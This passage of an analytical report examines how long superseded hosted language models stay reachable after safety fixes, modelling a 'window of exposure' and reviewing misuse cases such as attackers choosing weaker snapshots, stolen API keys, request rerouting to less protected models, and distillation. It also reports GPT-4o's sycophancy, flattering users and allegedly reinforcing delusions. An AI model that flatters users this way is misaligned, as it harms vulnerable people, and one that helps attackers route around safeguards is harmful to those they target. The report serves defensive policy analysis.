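The edit itself is usually small. In 94% of the migrations, developers had written the model's name directly into their source code rather than in a separate settings file, but they typically had to change it in only one file. Applications that only send a prompt and use the reply needed a median of six added lines. The median was 63 for applications that let the model use tools and 155 for those that search a document collection. It was 693 for those built on a fine-tuned model, because the customer's extra training does not carry over to a new base model.

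The amount of code does not explain the delay. Developers of the simplest applications were late 73% of the time, compared with 65% for fine-tuned models and 58% for document search. Being ready to switch did not help much either, as projects that already sent their requests through an intermediate layer that makes it easier to change models were still late on 70% of their changes.

Retesting the product on the new snapshot is a more plausible reason for delay in large companies than in Kim's sample, where only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned any kind of evaluation. Most of these developers seem to have changed the model name without retesting, so retesting would not explain their delay.

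Changing the model name is sometimes not enough, because some newer models reject settings that older ones accepted. Examples are a particular way of limiting reply length and any non-default temperature, the setting that controls how much the wording varies. About 7.5% of the commits mentioned such changes.

Other customers did not know about the deadline. Providers email the account owner, who may be a contractor who has since left, and several developers learned of the retirement only when their requests began to fail. In about 8% of genuine migrations, the application had hidden these failures, for example by showing an apology, an empty result or, in one program for identifying dog breeds, the answer "Golden Retriever" every time.

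Hosts can also leave customers little time to move. Microsoft names the official replacement for a model only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because it doesn't want to recommend a model that a better one will soon overtake. Customers with reserved capacity can start testing the replacement in their region only about 30 days before the old version is retired. A model normally stays on sale for 18 months, but a customer who waits for Microsoft's recommendation cannot use most of that time to prepare.

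Waiting can also be reasonable. A new patch may contain a mistake, but that risk falls as other people install it and report problems. Meanwhile, the risk of an attack rises as knowledge of the flaw spreads. It makes sense to install the patch once an attack becomes the greater risk. For a business with a pinned model, a new version that breaks its product causes an obvious and immediate loss, while a jailbreak may never happen or may harm someone else. A business that weighs the risks this way has little reason to switch versions before the shutdown date.

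Developers named a pinned snapshot as the reason for the breakage in only 6 of the 118 migrations that both of Kim's researchers judged genuine. The researchers agreed least on this question, and Kim treats the figure as a minimum.

### Automatic and manual upgrades on Azure

Azure's three upgrade settings correspond closely to the choices that people have with software updates.

| Azure setting | Nearest equivalent in software | When a new default version arrives | When the current version retires |
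|---|---|---|---|
| OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable | Automatic updates | Azure moves the customer to it | Azure moves the customer to the current default |
| OnceCurrentVersionExpired | An update forced when support ends | The customer stays on the old version | Azure moves the customer to the next available version |
| NoAutoUpgrade | Manual updates | The customer stays on the old version | Requests fail until the customer changes the version |

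Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before it changes the default version, and normally keeps the previous major version available until its retirement date. A customer whose product has problems after an automatic upgrade can go back, which makes upgrading less risky. But going back also restores any weakness the new version had removed.

Automatic upgrades can move customers further than an alias does, for example from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. Microsoft had to add GPT-5.1 to its regional Standard service in eight regions for that move, because the service had not offered it before. Customers with reserved capacity still have to start the move themselves, but Azure can then transfer their traffic within 20 to 30 minutes without interruption.

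### How much use older versions still get

*State of AI Engineering*, by the application-monitoring company Datadog, draws on records from more than 1,000 Datadog customers and concludes that teams adopt new models quickly but are slower to retire old ones. According to a summary by Claw Times, GPT-4o had an adoption rate of 22% in March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 19%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached 17% in its first month. GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests Datadog recorded, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-5.

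The summary does not define adoption, which could mean a share of customers or a share of requests, and it does not separate the snapshots of GPT-4o. Companies that pay to monitor their AI applications are probably more attentive than average. The figures also predate OpenAI's announcement that it would end GPT-4o on its API, so they show how customers behave when a better model is available but they have no deadline to switch.

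An installed patch replaces the faulty code, but a company that starts using a new model may keep the old one in other parts of its product. Alex Atallah, co-founder of OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, says in Datadog's report that around 70% of teams run three or more models. The 17% for Sonnet 4.6 therefore measures how fast customers took up the new model, not how fast they left Sonnet 4.5, and the window of exposure closes only when they leave the old model.

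### Hosted models and software side by side

| Point of comparison | Software on the customer's machines | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Typical delay | Half-life of about 100 days in the older model; median of 43 days to a full fix for flaws under attack in 2025 | Median change 158 days after the deprecation announcement, among projects that changed |
| Quickest customers | The 100 most popular websites fixed Heartbleed within 48 hours | Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% adoption in a month, but not always in place of an older model |
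| Effect of a reminder | Contacting operators raised patching by 47% | Long notice probably helps; about four in five projects were still late |
| Neglected installations | 9% of known-exploited flaws have no prospect of a fix soon | The model stops on a fixed day, or the host moves the customer to another |
| Who can end the delay for everyone | Nobody, though a large web host can patch many servers at once | The host, on its own service |
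| Cost of neglect to the customer | Often nothing visible until an attack | The product may break on the shutdown date |

The fixed shutdown date matters more if fewer customers would have left without it. Suppose that customers began leaving the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, with the same 100-day half-life as in software patching. Fewer than 3% of them would remain at the shutdown in January 2027, 17 months later. Kim's results suggest that the share is much higher, because many of the projects that were still on an old model when its provider announced the shutdown stayed until it stopped working. But Kim left out developers who had moved before the announcement, so the study cannot show what share of the original customers stayed. The hosts could calculate that share, because every request they receive contains the model's name.

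## How long and how large is the exposure if an attacker can choose the version?

As businesses move their products off an old snapshot, a known jailbreak works on fewer products. That helps against an attacker who has to go through someone else's product, but does little against one who has an account with a host that still sells the snapshot.

### Two routes to the old version

A shop whose customer-service chatbot is pinned to a snapshot with a known jailbreak is exposed much like a business that has not patched its web server. The shop put off the fix, and the shop suffers if a visitor gets the chatbot to reveal other customers' orders. The visitor cannot choose which version the shop runs, and has to find another vulnerable business once the shop migrates.

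Attackers do look for such businesses in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on accounts the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking group that planted malicious instructions in an AI company's automated testing system and so obtained the company's keys for several developers' models. The group then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days. Anthropic does not name the models behind those systems, so old versions may have had nothing to do with the attacks. But the number of applications that share a weakness matters, because an attacker who finds one way in can try it elsewhere with little effort.

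Exposure through direct access has no close equivalent in ordinary software. A criminal gains nothing by installing an unpatched web server on his own computer, because the flaw is useful only on a victim's machine. But someone who wants a model's help with a crime benefits from using a weakly protected version himself. His victims may never have used a language model, so they can't protect themselves by migrating to a newer version.

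### How long the window lasts

The window opens on the day the developer's fix reaches the newer versions. Before that day the jailbreak works on them too, so the old version adds no exposure of its own. To find when the window closes, list every pair of a version and a host on which the jailbreak still works, and take the latest retirement date:

window of exposure = latest retirement date among the unfixed pairs − date of the fix

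If four hosts retire a model within a month and a fifth keeps it for a year, the window of exposure lasts a year. The window has no end if the jailbreak works on an open-weight model.

Suppose someone finds a jailbreak that works on several Claude models. By 30 September 2026, Anthropic has trained the successors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to resist it, but Sonnet 4.5 remains vulnerable. This example uses an invented jailbreak with real retirement dates, and Anthropic did deprecate Sonnet 4.5 that day.

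| Host | Scheduled last day of Sonnet 4.5 | Days after the fix | Days during which a new customer could start using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | 30 November 2026 | 61 | 61 |
| Google Cloud | 30 November 2026 | 61 | About 30, if Google Cloud's general rule covers Claude |
| Amazon Bedrock | 8 April 2027 | 190 | 8 |

The window is 190 days because of Bedrock alone, since Google Cloud lists the same retirement date as Anthropic.

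Bedrock keeps the model longest but is the first to stop accepting new customers for it, because its legacy period began on 8 October. An attacker without an account therefore has 61 days, on Anthropic's API, while one with a Bedrock account that already uses the model has 190. On day 100, 8 January 2027, AWS moves the model into extended access, and Anthropic may then raise the price. That may lead some businesses to switch models sooner, but attackers using stolen accounts don't have that incentive because they don't pay the bill.

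A filter can close the window earlier. If all three hosts put a filter that stops this jailbreak in front of Sonnet 4.5 on day 10, the window is 10 days. If Anthropic and Google Cloud do so but AWS does not, the window stays open on AWS for the full 190 days. This assumes that the filter catches every attempt. A filter that caught 90% of attempts would cut a jailbreak's success rate from 40% to 4%, which could still be higher than its success rate on the successor.

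### How many applications the window covers

The size of the exposure depends on how many businesses are exposed during the window, as well as on the window's length. It can be measured in application-days, where one application exposed for one day is one application-day, by adding up the number of applications still running on the old version each day. This is a simple version of Schneier's area under the curve of danger, with every application and every day weighted equally.

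Suppose 1,000 applications on Bedrock use Sonnet 4.5 on the day of the fix, and half of those remaining leave every 60 days. If N is the number at the start, h the half-life and T the length of the window, the total is approximately

application-days = N × (h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

With N = 1,000, h = 60 and T = 190, the total exposure is about 77,000 application-days. On the last day, 111 applications still use the old version.

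The half-life is also invented, and the total depends heavily on it. The assumptions vary from row to row in the table, but in every row Bedrock keeps selling the model to existing customers until 8 April 2027.

| Assumption | Application-days | Applications left when their exposure ends | Window for an attacker with an established Bedrock account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody migrates | 190,000 | 1,000 | 190 days |
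| Half stay to the end; the rest have a 60-day half-life | 133,000 | 556 | 190 days |
| 100-day half-life, as in the older model of software patching | 106,000 | 268 | 190 days |
| 60-day half-life | 77,000 | 111 | 190 days |
| 60-day half-life, but all 1,000 are on Anthropic's API | 44,000 | 494 | 190 days |
| 30-day half-life | 43,000 | 12 | 190 days |
| 60-day half-life, with an effective filter on every host from day 10 | 9,400 | 891 | 10 days |

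Halving the half-life from 60 days to 30 removes more than 40% of the application-days, but an attacker with an account still has 190 days to use the jailbreak. The filter reduces both the application-days and the attacker's window, even while 891 of the 1,000 applications are still on the old version. A host that can fix a jailbreak with a filter therefore does not have to wait for its customers to change versions.

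The second row may match customers' behavior better than a constant half-life does. Many developers in Kim's study of migrations changed models only after the old one stopped working, and the last sites to fix Heartbleed took much longer than the first.

The main weakness of this measure is that it gives an abandoned hobby project the same weight as a bank's chatbot. Strangers pose little risk to an application that only summarises its owner's notes, unless someone can add text to the notes. A better measure would weight each application by how many people can send it text and by what it can do, such as issue refunds or read private records. No host has published the figures needed for this.

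### Why the average understates the risk

Now suppose the invented jailbreak works 40% of the time on the old version and 1% of the time on the new one, and that the old version handles 5% of all requests. The average attack success rate, weighted by traffic, is

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.95%

This figure applies to someone who sends the jailbreak to a model without knowing or caring which version answers. Someone who can choose will pick the old version and succeed 40% of the time. At any moment, exposure through direct access therefore depends on the highest success rate among the versions the attacker can reach.

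If customers migrate until the old version handles only 1% of traffic, the average success rate falls to 1.39%. At 0.1% of traffic, it is 1.04%. An attacker who can choose the version still succeeds 40% of the time until the last host withdraws or filters the old one. Releasing a safer model also lowers the average as customers adopt it, but it cannot lower the highest success rate among the available models.

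The difference matters because attackers can try again. At a 40% success rate, an attacker needs two and a half tries on average, and at 1%, a hundred. If each try were independent, five tries would succeed at least once 92% of the time on the old version and 5% of the time on the new one. These figures somewhat exaggerate the benefit of repetition, because a prompt that a model has refused four times will probably fail the fifth time too. A hundred failed attempts from one account are also more likely to attract the host's attention than two or three.

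An attacker gains less from choosing the version when the versions are similarly vulnerable. The fixed disguises in Franco's tests, for example, almost never worked on either Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, whereas published jailbreaks worked far less often on one release of GPT-3.5 than on the one before. The results for Fable 5.1 suggest that the oldest version is not always the most vulnerable. An attacker who does not know in advance which version is most vulnerable to a given jailbreak has to spend time testing them.

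Software that chooses a model for each request can also expose a weaker one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues warn in *RerouteGuard* (2026) that a user may be able to word a harmful request so that the software sends it to a cheaper, less protected model.

### Who can still reach the old version

Closing a deprecated model to new customers stops some people. In the example, anyone who first tried to use Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock after 8 October would fail. If the closure kept attackers out, the highest success rate among the versions on sale would matter less than it seems.

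Closing old models to new customers also makes bans more effective. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The operators were back within days, and some weeks later they were using subscriptions registered to new identities. On a host with this restriction, a new identity counts as a new customer, so someone who returned this way would lose access to the old version even if the ban did not keep them off the service. Anthropic's current terms for its own API do not include this restriction.

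People who already have suitable accounts keep their access, and anyone who steals those accounts' credentials gets the same access. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, used one company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic traced the keys in both cases to its customers' systems, not its own. If an account's owner still uses the old snapshot, neither the closure to new customers nor Bedrock's 15-day inactivity rule blocks the thief.

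So other customers' migration has some effect on direct access. Because of the inactivity rule, fewer stolen Bedrock accounts can reach the old snapshot as businesses leave it. But an attacker needs only one that can, so migration makes a usable account harder to find without reducing the success rate once the attacker has one.

Resellers further weaken the closure of old models to new customers, because one account can serve many people. Anthropic found one relay that sold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. If such a relay held an established account on an old model, its buyers could use that model without being customers of the host. An attacker who needs one exact snapshot could not be sure of getting it this way, though. Another group advertised cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to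 a different model and stole their login details.

### Which versions offenders have used

All this assumes that at least some attackers would choose an old version for its weaknesses. There is little public evidence on this, because developers often leave out the version when they describe misuse. In most of its cases, Anthropic's September 2026 report names at most the model families, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 reports titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* focus on offenders who combine models from several companies. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used "ChatGPT" to write code for automating social media logins, but ChatGPT has run on many models, so the name does not identify a snapshot.

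Two of Anthropic's cases support the assumption. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher in a country where it does not offer Claude had spent several weeks using it to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had already superseded twice, and switched to Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic deprecated Sonnet 4. Anthropic says the biological classifiers on its more capable models block such work, which pushed the researcher towards "weaker and less safeguarded models". It does not describe any failed attempts on the more capable models, so this explanation is partly an inference. The case suggests that in spring 2026 Sonnet 4 lacked the newer models' biological protections or had a looser form of them, which Anthropic's earlier statements had left unclear.

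Retiring old models may not solve this problem. After Anthropic deprecated Sonnet 4, the researcher moved from that lightly protected model to Haiku 4.5, which was also lightly protected. Haiku 4.5 was a current model, and in November 2026 Anthropic was still recommending it as the replacement for earlier Haiku models. The weakest version an attacker can reach may be a small model that the developer keeps selling because it is cheap, and retiring superseded snapshots would not remove it.

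In the other case, staff at Zhipu, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models, wanted to train a model on stronger American models' answers to hacking exercises, a practice called distillation. They first tried Claude Fable but gave up when Anthropic's hacking safeguards got in the way. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, according to Anthropic "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". Opus 4.6 had already been superseded, since Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026 and Fable in June.

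This is the clearest recorded example of someone choosing an older model for its safeguards, but Zhipu's staff may have cared more about leaving Fable than about getting an old version of Opus. They used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other company's answers, and that company's model was its newest. Anthropic also reports the comparison with Fable but none with Opus 4.8, which Zhipu was using around the same time to extract Claude's reasoning.

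Other offenders wanted the most capable model they could get. At the relay with more than a dozen customers, one used Opus 5, released only in July, to draft a grant application in about an hour on the group of viruses that includes smallpox. The proposal was about weakening the viruses, so the classifiers did not block it. The Russian-speaking group that attacked AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Alibaba's distillation campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but Anthropic does not explain why those versions were targeted.

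Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one distillation case. This is weak evidence that offenders were avoiding its best-protected models, because Fable was on sale for less than three of the nine months covered and Mythos was open only to approved users. Anthropic also published only notable cases that it had detected, so they can't show how often ordinary offenders pick an old version. It has analysed a much larger sample of 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, sorting their activity by technique and giving each actor a risk score. If old versions appeared more often in those accounts than in Anthropic's ordinary traffic, that would be much better evidence than a few case studies, although offenders might also use old versions because they are cheaper.

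An attacker can also use other companies' models. After the bans, the platform for life scientists was changed to send biology prompts that Claude would refuse to more permissive models from other companies. The platform's developer wrote a test that failed if one of these prompts reached Claude. Closing an old Claude snapshot would have made little difference to this group. The formula for the window still holds, but the list of versions and hosts has to include every model that gives the attacker comparable help.

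Attackers who build software on a hosted model can have a reason to avoid pinning. In November 2025, Google Cloud described PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that regularly requested new code from Gemini to help it evade antivirus programs. Its author used the alias gemini-1.5-flash-latest, which Google thought made the malware more resilient to model deprecation. Using it would also have moved the malware to a better-protected release whenever Google pointed the alias at one.

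## How much harm does continued access to an old model add?

An attacker who can choose the version gets answers more often from a weakly protected old snapshot, but those answers may not help much. The attacker could also use a search engine, run an open-weight model on a rented computer, or keep trying to jailbreak a newer model. The harm added by continued access depends on how much more the old snapshot provides than the best of these alternatives.

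This comparison matters when someone uses a model directly, but not when they attack a product built on it. An attacker who wants a shop's customer records has to get them from the shop's own chatbot, so a better model elsewhere can't replace it.

### Open-weight models as an alternative

The main reason to think old snapshots add little harm is that open-weight models soon catch up with them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

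Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the lag on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has averaged four months since January 2026. For hacking alone, its *Open-weight models* page gave a lag of six to seven months in October.

Old snapshots often stay on sale for much longer than that. If a model is at the frontier on release and stays on sale for 12 to 14 months, as several recent Claude models have, then at AISI's 2026 lag an open-weight model of similar hacking ability exists for the last five to ten of those months. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o will have been on sale for 29 months when OpenAI shuts it down. Even with a ten-month lag, an open-weight equal will have existed for about 19 of those months.

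Open-weight models can also be easier to misuse. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it did much worse at offensive hacking than the leading American models, but its safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations. Someone who finds that level of help sufficient doesn't need an old Claude snapshot and a jailbreak that still works on it. If they run the model on their own computer, there is also no host to notice the misuse and ban them.

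### Where an old model still has an advantage

The argument from open-weight models is weakest just after a model is superseded. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 three months after the date in Sonnet 3.7's name. If Sonnet 3.7 was at the frontier in February 2025, AISI's lag figure for that year implies that open-weight models matched its hacking ability between August and December. Sonnet 3.7 could therefore have given attackers more hacking ability than any open-weight model for three to seven months after Opus 4 came out.

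A lag of a few months also means a sizable difference in capability. The average gap Epoch AI measured was 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

An old model can also be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that rarely complies. The hypothetical jailbreak works 40% of the time on the old version and 1% on the new one, so an attacker needs about forty times as many attempts on the new version, and its answers would have to be far better to justify them. The old version loses this advantage if an open-weight model that always complies is good enough for the task.

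Other harms, such as writing scam messages or harassing someone, require little ability from a model, so an old model can do them nearly as well as a new one. But a small open-weight model can do them too, so an old hosted snapshot adds little except convenience.

Convenience may matter more than the benchmarks suggest. The bird flu researcher whom Anthropic caught in 2026 could have used open-weight models, but apparently found a weaker hosted model worth the trouble of getting around Anthropic's regional ban.

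### Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's release of Opus 4 in May 2025 is the best-documented case of a developer protecting a new model more strongly while still selling its predecessor. Sonnet 3.7, which lacked Opus 4's biological classifiers at the time, stayed on Anthropic's API for another nine months.

Before the release, Anthropic ran a trial to measure how much a model adds to a search engine. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only internet access, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only score. Anthropic had tested Sonnet 3.7 in an earlier round, and the corresponding ratio was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated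 grading.

Because the trial removed the safeguards, it shows roughly what an attacker would gain from a jailbreak that always worked. Compared with internet access alone, Sonnet 3.7 gave a 53% improvement and Opus 4 gave 153%, nearly three times as much. The table compares the models on this and other tests.

| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
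| Weapon-planning trial, relative to internet only | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant extra risk from 5 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 | Low concern below 0.50; high above 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.720 | Same |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts, out of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 | 27 |
| Creative biology questions | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 | None |

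Opus 4 was clearly stronger on long tasks with many steps, but the three models were nearly equal on knowledge questions. An offender using Sonnet 3.7 would therefore have lost little if they wanted facts, but a good deal if they needed help with a whole project. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the models for three days, similarly thought that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process and that Sonnet 4 did not. Both models made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

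The ratios are imprecise because they depend heavily on the internet-only group's score, which had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. If that group had averaged 38%, Opus 4's ratio would have been about 1.7. Anthropic also considers the weapons questions unreliable because people grade them, and says it is unsure how gains in such tests translate to the real world.

Some of the tests also could not show whether Sonnet 3.7 was already dangerous. It scored above the expert average of 22.1% on a test of virology questions with images. Epoch AI found that models quickly exceeded expert scores on most published multiple-choice tests of this kind. A developer can conclude that the test is too easy, as Anthropic did here, or that its models crossed a dangerous level before it had protections ready. Anthropic relied on the harder tests, where Sonnet 3.7 was well short of its thresholds.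 Opus 4 was also below the planning trial's lower threshold, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out the need for stronger protections.

For this pair, keeping the old model available probably added very little harm. Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released alongside Opus 4, also lacked the new classifiers and was at least as strong as Sonnet 3.7 on the long tasks. Withdrawing Sonnet 3.7 in May 2025 would have stopped jailbreaks that worked only on that model, but attackers could still have found the same abilities in Sonnet 4.

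OpenAI's releases offer a less useful comparison. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, became the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in hacking ability under its safety policy, which brought extra safeguards. OpenAI applied the designation as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The designation alone therefore doesn't show that its predecessor, GPT-5.2, was much less capable.

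### GPT-4o, a harm without a jailbreak

An old model can also harm its own users, even when nobody tries to get past its safeguards. GPT-4o tended to agree with users and flatter them, a fault called sycophancy. Critics say that in the worst cases it encouraged delusions or dependence.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT, where it served hundreds of millions of people. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update within days because it had made the model too flattering. Some users valued the older style. VentureBeat cites New York Times reporting on people who used GPT-4o as a romantic partner or their main source of comfort.

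When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's usual choices. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access again. OpenAI (2026) later wrote that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming off GPT-4o, and preferred its "conversational style and warmth".

The same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him and discouraged him from seeking help. In November, families and users filed seven more lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides or delusions. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. Raine died while GPT-4o was still ChatGPT's default model, before GPT-5 was released. If the allegations are true, his case shows that GPT-4o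 could do serious harm, but not how much harm OpenAI added by restoring it.

In November 2025 an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon also criticized GPT-4o, calling it "insufficiently aligned", meaning that its behavior did not match what its developers should want. He hoped that it would soon "die", and later apologized for the wording but not for the view. He argued that training the model on users' approval had made it prone to flatter users and reinforce delusions, and that the campaign to save it was evidence of this. If he is right, the fault that made GPT-4o risky also made it hard to retire, because the people most affected were the most likely to ask OpenAI to keep it.

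On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did. It gave three reasons: it had improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and given users more control over tone, including warmth; most users had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% still chose GPT-4o each day; and retiring the old model would let it focus on the models most people used. The announcement did not mention sycophancy or the lawsuits.

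Even a 0.1% share is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. These people were probably more attached to GPT-4o than the average user, since they had chosen it over several newer models. Usage figures are therefore a poor guide to how much harm an old model can still do, just as the average attack success rate is a poor guide to how often an attacker who picks the version will succeed.

OpenAI made no change to the API that day, and the dated GPT-4o snapshots remain available there until January 2027, eleven months after the model left ChatGPT. These snapshots may not behave like the model people campaigned for. OpenAI offered developers the ChatGPT version separately, as chatgpt-4o-latest, and scheduled it to retire on 16 February 2026. The remaining snapshots date from August and November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew. They may still be more sycophantic than GPT-5.2,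 but evidence about ChatGPT in 2025 isn't enough to tell whether they are.

Any remaining exposure comes through pinned applications, such as a companionship app that a business built on one of these snapshots. The app's users may not know which model it runs on. A filter would also help less here than it does against jailbreaks. A classifier can look for weapon-making instructions, but a flattering reply consists of ordinary sentences, and the harm may build up only over weeks of conversation. The more reliable fix is probably a change to the model's weights, which the app's users would get when the business switches models.

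### Old models as a fallback for flagged requests

Some developers send flagged requests to an older model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, and so use the older model's lower capability as a safeguard. Legitimate users still get an answer, and attackers get less help than the newest model could give.

Anthropic does this most widely. When it launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology requests because its tests suggested the model could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, which is less capable in that field. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier to let through more harmless questions, such as those about lab results, and biology fallbacks in its tests fell by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design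 still go to Opus 5.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also have their own fallbacks. These differ by subject because a model can improve a lot in one field and little in another.

| Model that receives the request | Subject that triggers the filter | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers |
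| Claude Opus 5 | Offensive hacking | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Offensive hacking | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Dual-use biology, or building frontier language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | Extracting the model's hidden reasoning | Anthropic blocks the request |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, in June 2026 | High-risk hacking | GPT-5.2 answers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, in June 2026 | Hacking or biology | Extra checks; the user may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna |

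Anthropic's apps switch to another model automatically unless the user turns this off, and a notice identifies the model that answered. Software that uses the API gets a refusal unless its developer has set up a fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers that they can usually get an answer by sending the refused request to another Claude model. Anthropic is relying mainly on the other model being less able to help, not on refusals. The other model also has safeguards and may refuse too.

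Anthropic originally lowered the quality of Fable 5's help with training frontier language models without telling the user. After strong criticism, it replaced this with an open switch to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Open switching can still confuse people who test models. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer itself, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Someone who got a harmful reply to a request sent to Fable 5 could therefore have jailbroken Opus 4.8 without realising it.

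OpenAI has used an older model in the same way. Its *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that sent high-risk hacking requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, though security professionals could verify their identity to keep the newer model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced extra checks that can delay or block a reply. Users who don't want to wait may be offered a retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model of the same generation, and OpenAI doesn't make that switch silently. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* described errors and temporary loss of access for suspicious hacking activity on the API, with no fallback to another model.

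These arrangements support the view that a less capable model adds less harm, at least in the subjects the developers have tested. They also depend on the fallback model being less capable, and Opus 5.5's biology requests go to its immediate predecessor, Opus 5. If later tests showed that Opus 5 was more capable in biology than Anthropic had thought, its looser biology filters would matter much more. Falling back to an old model also gives the developer a reason to keep it running. Anthropic cannot retire Opus 4.8 without choosing another destination for hacking requests from Opus 5 and 5.5, whereas OpenAI can offer Luna as an alternative without keeping an earlier generation on sale.

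## What can shorten the window, at what cost, and who can require it?

A host can close the window of exposure to a known jailbreak by withdrawing the old snapshot or by putting a filter in front of it that catches the jailbreak. It can also limit who may use the snapshot, so that fewer people can exploit the jailbreak. Customers whose products depend on the old version usually bear most of the burden.

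| Measure | Exposure through a pinned application | Exposure through direct access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency retirement | Ends on that host | Ends on that host | Products stop working before customers can test a replacement |
| Closing the model to new customers | No change | Ends for people without a suitable account | Newcomers cannot repeat earlier work on the model |
| Cutting off inactive accounts | Little change | Fewer stolen accounts reach the model | Products that run rarely can fail |
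| Forced upgrade | Ends for the customers it covers | Ends on that host if it covers everyone | Behavior changes without the customer's testing |
| Higher price for late users | Falls if customers leave sooner | Hardly changes | Customers who cannot move pay more |
| Extending a filter to the old version | Falls as far as the filter works | Falls as far as the filter works | The filter blocks some harmless requests and uses computing power |
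| One retirement date on every host | Ends sooner on the slower hosts | Ends sooner on the slower hosts | Customers there have less time to migrate |

### Emergency retirement

OpenAI promises its minimum notice periods "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model on Azure with less notice if the model has security or compliance problems. GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock follows OpenAI's retirement terms, including the safety and compliance exceptions, so OpenAI could presumably end that model on AWS as quickly as on its own API. OpenAI does not define a safety concern or set a minimum for the faster timeline, and Microsoft refers customers to its terms of service.

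No published retirement clearly rests on one of these clauses. OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns gives a replacement for each model but no reasons. Anthropic has published its retirements since September 2024 and has not given safety as the reason for any of them. OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o, but it gave the same notice for GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both models, and a weakness in one model would not explain retiring all four together. OpenAI gave 88 days' notice for gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, a preview model for cybersecurity work, though its policy would have allowed about two weeks.

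The reluctance is understandable, because products can break even when customers have had time to prepare. The Anthropic retirements studied in *When the Model Retires* came with 60 to 114 days' notice. Yet the two researchers who checked a sample of the data found that something had stopped working in 63% of genuine migrations from Anthropic's models after shutdown, compared with 29% for Google's and 19% for OpenAI's. An emergency retirement would give businesses only days or hours to prepare.

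### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

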